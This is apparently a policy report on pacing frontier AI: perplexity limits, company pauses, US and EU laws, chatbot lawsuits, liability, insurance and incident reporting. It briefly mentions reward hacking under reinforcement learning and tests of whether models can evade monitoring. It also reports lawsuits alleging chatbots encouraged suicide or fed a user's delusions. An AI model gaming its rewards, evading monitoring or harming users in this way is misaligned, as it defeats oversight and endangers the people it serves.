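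A developer can measure perplexity before it has finished training a model, and the score does not hit a ceiling as it does on many tests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's curve and called the measure an excellent research tool, but he thought it had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Perplexity describes a model after pretraining and does not capture what it learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

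Kaplan compared OpenAI's published scores with an index of what the finished models could do. The figures come from ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining score (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

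A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan adds that developers could game the measure or respond to a limit by doing more reinforcement learning. Faulty rewards in reinforcement learning can teach a model to maximize its score instead of doing what people want, so the limit could make AI less safe.

He would combine several tools, including tests of finished models, direct tests of whether they can evade monitoring, outside auditors and a waiting period before internal use. This combination would be harder to game but also harder to enforce, because companies could disagree about each part. OpenAI also wanted to use perplexity alongside other evaluations, so the two companies' positions are closer than the argument suggests. Neither has settled who would do the checking. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry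 AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes that Pachocki's proposal did not specify the verifier or the safety milestone. Companies also train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, which makes their perplexity scores hard to compare.

### Restraint, gesture or strategy

There is good evidence that the companies gave something up. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later said that this had probably used up much of a several-month lead. In the simplest game-theory model of release, going early is always better, so no firm would hold back. The pauses suggest that waiting was only a modest disadvantage, that the companies' leaders cared about more than profit, or that they feared an accident would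 hurt their own company.

Critics say the restraint was too small for the danger the companies describe. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Lifland wants a pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If Amodei is right about what could happen within a year, delays of days or weeks are hard to defend as a sufficient response. A better argument for them is that a company that has tried a 14-day wait will know more about how to run a longer one.

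Leading AI developers often justify moving fast by citing the risk that China would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American work. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from, which weakens the case against a slowdown of some months, though not necessarily against one of several years.

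Some people suspect that Anthropic mainly wants to protect its position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that limited every company's pace would preserve the leader's advantage, and audits cost small companies a larger share of their revenue than large ones. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the six-week delay made headlines, but this is weak evidence for the suspicion because index funds had to buy the shares that day.

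Amodei's proposals would probably be different if Anthropic only wanted to burden its rivals. The ban he proposes on using the newest model for research would hurt the leading companies most, because that is where the model is most useful. He also wants to keep full liability for harm and let states pass stricter laws, both of which would be expensive for Anthropic. Anthropic's motives may well be mixed. As Bueno de Mesquita argued, a firm in a race can sincerely want common rules and still not slow down much on its own.

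If companies are in that position, voluntary pauses put the most careful ones at a disadvantage. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say that any policy on the pace of AI should avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious developers. The obvious way to do that is a rule that binds all developers.

### What the law requires

Three sets of rules aim directly at frontier developers.

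| Law | Start date | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, secure the models, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

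California's SB 53 goes a little beyond disclosure, because a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined. But the company writes the framework, so the law gives it a reason to promise less. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. That may be ordinary legal caution, but it also means the state can't necessarily enforce the stricter promises.

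The law also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to ITHome, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer. Many highly capable models may therefore be exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model. The EU's threshold for presuming that a model is in its strictest category is a tenth as high.

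California's $1 million fine equals the daily maximum under the Texas winter rule, but Texas also inspects plants to check that they are ready for winter. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million. The EU's rules also come closest to an external standard, because they require developers to reduce risks as well as describe them, and the regulator can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model. The EU sets no numerical safety level for models, so much depends on what the regulator accepts as enough.

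Amodei now says nobody should rely on technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. He wants the US government to be able to block a model's release and its use inside the company that developed it. Lifland agrees, but he expects officials to face disputed judgement calls because the science of measuring these risks is so immature.

### Could the industry inspect itself?

The accord's regular meetings and the embedded evaluators could grow into an industry inspection body like INPO, which the nuclear utilities founded after Three Mile Island. The developers have a similar motive, because an accident at one company that was worse than the Hugging Face attack could anger voters and lead to strict laws for all of them. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if that attack had happened to it.

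INPO's methods would be harder to copy. Most utilities were local monopolies when they began inspecting one another, but OpenAI would be unlikely to let engineers from its competitor Anthropic study its training methods, and doing so would raise antitrust concerns. An AI inspectorate would need its own staff, or people from groups such as METR, and would have to pay them enough to keep them from joining the companies they inspect.

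An AI inspectorate would also need a way to make companies act on its criticism. INPO's criticism achieved little at Peach Bottom until the government regulator closed the plant, and no American agency has comparable power over a frontier developer. If an inspectorate had told OpenAI that nobody could judge Astra's safety, OpenAI could still have released it.

Amodei compares his evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks, but Mother Jones finds the current arrangement far less independent than bank examiners are expected to be. The companies could fix some of this without waiting for Congress. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside board choose the evaluators, and give up the right to remove findings from reports to that board, while still keeping trade secrets out of public versions. They could also all use the same tests, so that directors could compare their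 company with its rivals, as nuclear executives can. A developer that refused to join would face no penalty, but its customers, recruits and insurers would know it had refused.

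## Liability, insurance and the European Union's delayed AI standards

Where no regulator sets a minimum standard for AI, an injured person can still sue, and an insurer can refuse to cover a careless company. These risks could make companies spend more on reliability without a new safety law. The European Union passed a safety law for AI in sensitive areas such as hiring and policing, but in 2026 it postponed the main duties by a year or more. Until those duties begin, Europeans too depend heavily on courts and insurers.

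### How voluntary guidance becomes evidence in court

An American who sues over an injury often has to prove negligence, meaning a lack of due care. No general rule sets how much testing a chatbot needs, so the court decides using expert testimony, industry practice and published guidance.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards have legal weight. Its main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. A company can ignore the framework without being fined. But after an accident, the victim's lawyers can use the framework to show that a precaution was well known, and a company that followed it can offer that as evidence of care.

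A company can't defend itself just by showing that its competitors were equally careless. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, even though tugboats commonly went without one, because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo. A court could reason the same way about AI. Suppose a $50,000 test lowers the chance of a $10 million harm by one percentage point. The test prevents $100,000 of harm on average, so skipping it is hard to defend even if no rival runs it. In practice, it is hard to show that the test would have lowered the risk by that much.

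NIST's framework describes how to organise risk management but sets no maximum error rate, so two companies could both follow it and sell products of very different quality. Kierans and colleagues want a stricter version in which companies record how they weighed risks against other goals. They argue that thorough records would reduce the liability of responsible developers. That seems right for a company that acts on what it finds. But if a company finds a fault and releases the product anyway, the same records become the plaintiff's best evidence, so fear of lawsuits can also lead companies to record less.

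### Lawsuits over chatbots

The best-known American cases concern people who died or became seriously ill after long conversations with a chatbot. Many plaintiffs claim product liability as well as negligence. Under strict product liability, even a careful maker can owe compensation for a defective product, though American courts often judge a design by whether a safer one was practical.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company's app lets people talk with invented characters. Garcia alleged that the company lacked proper safeguards and did not respond adequately when her son wrote about harming himself. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let her claims about the app's design and missing warnings go ahead.

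Lawyers disagree about how much that ruling decided. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because the claims concerned specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that whether a chatbot is a product remained an open question. The answer matters because product liability law doesn't cover services, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service".

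In January 2026, Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle the Garcia case and four similar ones (Duffy, 2026, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The terms were not public, and the court never ruled on whether the company had taken enough care.

Character.AI and OpenAI made their products safer after families sued. In autumn 2025, Character.AI said it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT after the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Character.AI made its change before it settled, without a court order. The lawsuits probably contributed, but they also brought bad publicity and new laws in California,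 and the effects of these pressures are hard to separate.

In February 2026 a California court consolidated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises eight of them, five of which involve deaths. Four rely on negligence per se, a rule that lets a plaintiff prove carelessness by showing that the defendant broke a law meant to prevent the harm. Here that law is California's ban on deliberately encouraging suicide. A statute requiring specific safety tests for chatbots could serve the same purpose and would be much easier to apply.

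In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that OpenAI had objected to a parallel case in state court over his mother's death. The judge decided only that both cases could continue.

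It is harder to hold developers liable for harm to strangers than for harm to users. A woman is suing OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts widely accept that argument, developers will have less reason to spend money on detecting dangerous users.

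Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. In their complaints, the states say OpenAI did not keep a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Iowa also sued over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

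If the states win, breaking public promises about safety will be riskier for companies. They may respond by making fewer promises, and California's SB 53 has the same weakness.

### A developer that ran out of money

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023, and its app had more than 20 million monthly users. The company owed more than $50 million, and Disney's $20 million offer will be the opening bid in an auction, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. If nobody bids more and all creditors rank equally, they will get at most 40 cents on the dollar before legal costs. A family that later wins a case against the company could collect little.

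Character.AI told the court that high development costs had caused its failure, though its public statement also mentioned legal and regulatory problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). Whatever the cause, a popular AI company can become judgment-proof, or unable to pay damages, within a few years.

The families had also sued Google, which could afford to pay damages. Character.AI's founders had worked at Google before starting the company and have since returned. Google said it never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model. Shavell's case for making a richer party liable depends on that party having some control over the risk, so if Google is right, suing it would compensate victims without making the chatbot safer.

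### How liability changes users' own checking

When a professional relies on a faulty AI answer, a court could hold either the professional or the developer responsible for the harm. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) models how this choice affects the developer's effort to make answers accurate and the user's effort to check them.

Suppose an architect can earn $10,000 by approving a design. Half of such designs have a flaw that would do $100,000 of harm to other people and cost the architect $30,000 in lost reputation. An AI system reports whether the design is sound. When it has reliable information it is always right, and otherwise it guesses. For $1,000, the architect can check the AI's work, which detects guessing four times out of five. Applied to these invented numbers, the formulas show what the architect does when the AI approves a design.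 The percentages are the share of cases in which the AI has reliable information.

| Who pays for the $100,000 of harm | Rejects the design anyway | Checks the AI's work | Trusts the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The architect | Below 57% | 57% to 98% | Above 98% |
| The developer | Below 18% | 18% to 75% | Above 75% |
| The developer, when the architect would lose only $5,000 in reputation | Never | Never | Always |

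In the model, an architect who pays for the harm makes the choices that are best for everyone, given how good the AI is. If the developer pays instead, the architect stops checking an AI that is reliable 90% of the time, although checking would be worthwhile. If the AI is reliable only 40% of the time, the architect checks it and sometimes goes ahead, although it would be better to reject the design. In other cases, users who fear for their reputation avoid the AI altogether because they know they would not check it.

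But making the architect pay removes the developer's incentive to improve the AI. Customers in the model can't see how much work the developer put into accuracy, so they won't pay extra for it, and the developer does none of it. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that users should be liable only where their checking is essential. As AI becomes more accurate, users' checking adds less, and the case for making developers pay gets stronger.

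In Tsoy's model, moving liability between a provider and its customers changed nothing, because they could divide the safety work by contract. A contract can't divide the work this way if the customer can't tell how much of it the provider did.

A court could also make the developer pay only if the user had checked the AI's work. This would give both the developer and the user a reason to take care, but the user would need to keep proof of the check. Users might also make only token checks, like the programmers who treated a passed test as a guarantee that their code was correct.

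### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union is shifting more liability onto makers. From December 9, 2026, member states must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that explicitly covers software, including AI. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. It applies to products that reach the market after that date and excludes free open-source software that is not supplied commercially.

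Under the directive, a software maker can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a security update. If a company builds another firm's faulty AI model into its product, a person harmed by the product may be able to claim against both. Neither can use a contract to limit its liability to that person, so the caps common in software licences don't protect them from these claims. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses.

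The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, and businesses can't claim under it. A shop that loses sales because its AI agent fails still has to rely on its contract and national law for compensation. The same is usually true of a person who misses out on a loan because of a faulty score.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have made some of these other claims easier. Victims would still have had to show fault, but courts could have presumed in some cases that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in 2025. These claims now depend on each country's rules, and it can be very difficult to prove how a company's mistake led to an AI system's output.

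### When insurers act as inspectors

A company that may have to pay for harm can buy insurance, which weakens its incentive to be careful unless the insurer acts to preserve it. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, insurers can charge riskier customers more, make customers pay the first part of any loss, inspect them, require certain precautions, and refuse claims from those who broke the terms. American car insurers went further, developing crash tests long before the federal safety agency did and later lobbying for compulsory airbags.

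These methods have had mixed results. The table summarises research that the paper reviews.

| Type of insurance | Apparent effect |
|---|---|
| Oil spills and leaking storage tanks | Less harm |
| Frequent, minor pollution | More harm in one study and slightly less in another |
| Cars whose drivers agree to monitoring | Drivers became about 30% safer |
| Cyberattacks | Some insurers hired lawyers who helped companies hide damaging findings |
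| Employment claims | Insurers mainly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits |

Insurers seem to do the most to prevent harm when a single loss could be very large, because learning from a long series of such claims would be too expensive. People in the industry say insurers give far more attention to policies worth more than about $100 million than to smaller ones. Insurers also do more when the law is clear about who must pay. When the outcome of a lawsuit depends on what a company knew, a good lawyer may reduce the insurer's costs more cheaply than a better safety system would.

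Tomei and colleagues describe how commercial property owners responded to rising premiums in areas prone to natural disasters. Some installed new roofs and made other repairs to get better rates. Others agreed to bear more of each loss themselves, which lowers the premium but leaves the building just as weak. An AI company could likewise cut its premium by testing more or by buying less cover.

### What insurers cover now

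Companies probably already have insurance for many ordinary AI mistakes, such as a chatbot that invents a refund policy. Few insurance policies mention AI, but their general wording may cover such mistakes, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour.

Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers can use in general liability policies from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the policyholder to bear these losses itself, which gives a rich company more reason to be careful. If the company has little money, the exclusion mainly means that the people it harms go uncompensated.

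Insurance mostly doesn't cover large disasters. Policies almost always exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit what the insurer pays for any one mistake. If a company has a limit of $5 million per claim and 50 customers sue over the same data breach, the insurer pays $5 million in total. Insurers therefore have little reason to inspect AI developers for the risks that could do the most damage.

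### Could the leading developers pay?

Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* tested whether AI developers could pay a sudden bill of $20 billion, which Trout takes to be about the most commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, since each has yearly revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout found it plausible that many smaller developers could not. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because they were losing money and would have had to raise more from investors to pay the bill.

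OpenAI and Anthropic have both grown since Trout wrote in December 2025. He used a valuation of $300 billion for OpenAI, but its valuation had reached $852 billion by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). Anthropic has since sold shares to the public. Raising $20 billion should now be easier for both, but they would still have to get the money from investors, and an accident that bad could frighten investors away.

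How much a developer's limited funds weaken its incentive to take care depends on the size of the potential loss. Amodei has warned of AI agents doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which could exceed what even some of the largest developers could pay. But for losses up to $20 billion, Trout concludes that a lack of money is not the main reason leading developers take too little care. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He puts more weight on competition for customers, founders' optimism, and the fact that safety research costs one company money but helps all of them.

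Trout argues that insurance could still help with those problems, because insurers don't gain customers when a developer releases a model early, and they have long experience of rare disasters. He proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer that the developers own together. The mutual could inspect each member and pay for safety research that all of them use. Under his proposal, a developer could not insure only through a "captive", an insurer it owns alone, because it would then be inspecting itself.

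The timing of the payments may matter, as the American nuclear industry illustrates. Since 1975, reactor owners have had to share the cost of a very large accident at any owner's plant, but they pay only after it happens. This obligation did not lead them to inspect one another until after the accident at Three Mile Island. Trout therefore prefers premiums that companies pay in advance.

Such a policy would be difficult to price. Trout finds that insurers can handle known risks that are hard to measure but struggle with risks nobody has thought of. If a mutual set its premiums too low, its members might feel safer than they were. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in AI insurance but did not fund the research.

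### What the AI Act requires, and why the standards were late

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including many that companies and governments use in hiring, education, policing, migration and essential services. A high-risk system must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as people use it. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. The system must cope with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased output will distort what it learns next.

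The AI Act doesn't specify what level of accuracy is appropriate. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Without the standards, a company that makes software for sorting job applications has to guess which errors to measure and how many to allow.

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline. The request came more than a year before the Act became law, so the committees began work while legislators were still changing the text. Experts from many countries and companies also had to agree. Existing international standards were of limited help because they dealt mainly with risks to the organisation using AI, while the Act protects people's health, safety and rights.

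In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Under its proposal, the duties would have begun some months after the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. That would have given companies with experts on the standards committees a reason to work slowly. The amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 sets fixed dates instead. It moved the duties for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

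The delay also weakens the new liability rules. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if it didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm the victim suffered. Victims can't rely on this presumption for breaches of the AI Act's high-risk duties until those duties apply.

### Investing now or waiting

A company has two reasons to wait when a rule is postponed. It can keep its money for longer, and it can find out what the final standard says before paying to meet it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a system reliable enough costs $1 million and the company can earn 10% a year on its money. Waiting 16 months saves it about $120,000. If the company invests now, there is also a 30% chance that it will have to spend another $600,000 because the final standard differs from what it expected. Avoiding that risk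 is worth about $160,000 today, so waiting saves about $280,000 in total.

Waiting also costs the company money, because its system fails more often in the meantime. If the extra failures cost it $150,000 a year, it loses $200,000 over the 16 months, which is less than it saves, so it waits. If the same failures also cost other people $1 million a year, the delay costs them about $1.3 million.

Investing now would be cheaper than waiting if the company had to pay for just over 6% of the harm to others. Publishing a good draft of the standard could have a similar effect, even without liability. If the draft removed the risk of having to do the work twice, waiting would save only $120,000, and the company would invest straight away.

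Companies may also wait because they expect another delay. A company that prepared for August 2026 spent money early on compliance that its rivals could put off, and it may be less willing to believe the next deadline. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market before the deadline until their design changes significantly. The delay gives companies more time to sell systems under that exemption, and a reason to release them before the new deadline.

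It is too early to tell how many companies have stopped preparing, since the amendment took effect only in July. Those that sell to cautious customers may continue, just as many hospitals tested their predictive AI without a rule requiring it. Others may let the work lapse, as Texas power plant owners did when winter preparation was only a recommendation. A legal deadline gives companies more reason to prepare than a recommendation does, as long as they believe the deadline will hold.

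### Designing a system for reporting incidents

Courts, insurers and standards writers need to know how AI systems fail. By November 2025, only China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted laws requiring companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026). Volunteers and researchers also run public databases of AI incidents, but these often lack the detail that would help prevent similar failures, and companies contribute little to them.

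Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. They found that a government first has to decide whether it wants to learn from failures or hold someone responsible for them. A single reporting system rarely does both well, because people who fear a fine don't volunteer information.

Aviation solves this by having a separate system for voluntary reports. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but it handed that system to NASA, which has no power to punish airlines. NASA keeps secret who filed each report, and the people who file get some protection from penalties. A similar body for AI could collect near misses, such as an agent that almost deleted a customer's database. An engineer would be much more likely to report a near miss to that body than to a state government that was suing the company.

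As Gailmard and colleagues propose, companies should have to report serious harm, and those reports should go to a regulator that can investigate and order changes. The regulator also needs to hear from people outside the company. American agencies learn about pesticide poisoning from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres, because no single group sees all the cases. Evidence of harm from AI is scattered in the same way. A parent may notice a child's distress and a doctor may treat it, but only the developer has the full record of the conversations.

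Wei and Heim note that some AI developers don't give users a way to report harm to the company, and that existing forms don't always include a question about what happened. A better form would cost very little. Insurers could also use pooled reports to estimate the risk of different AI systems, so they wouldn't have to charge everyone the same premium or exclude AI altogether.
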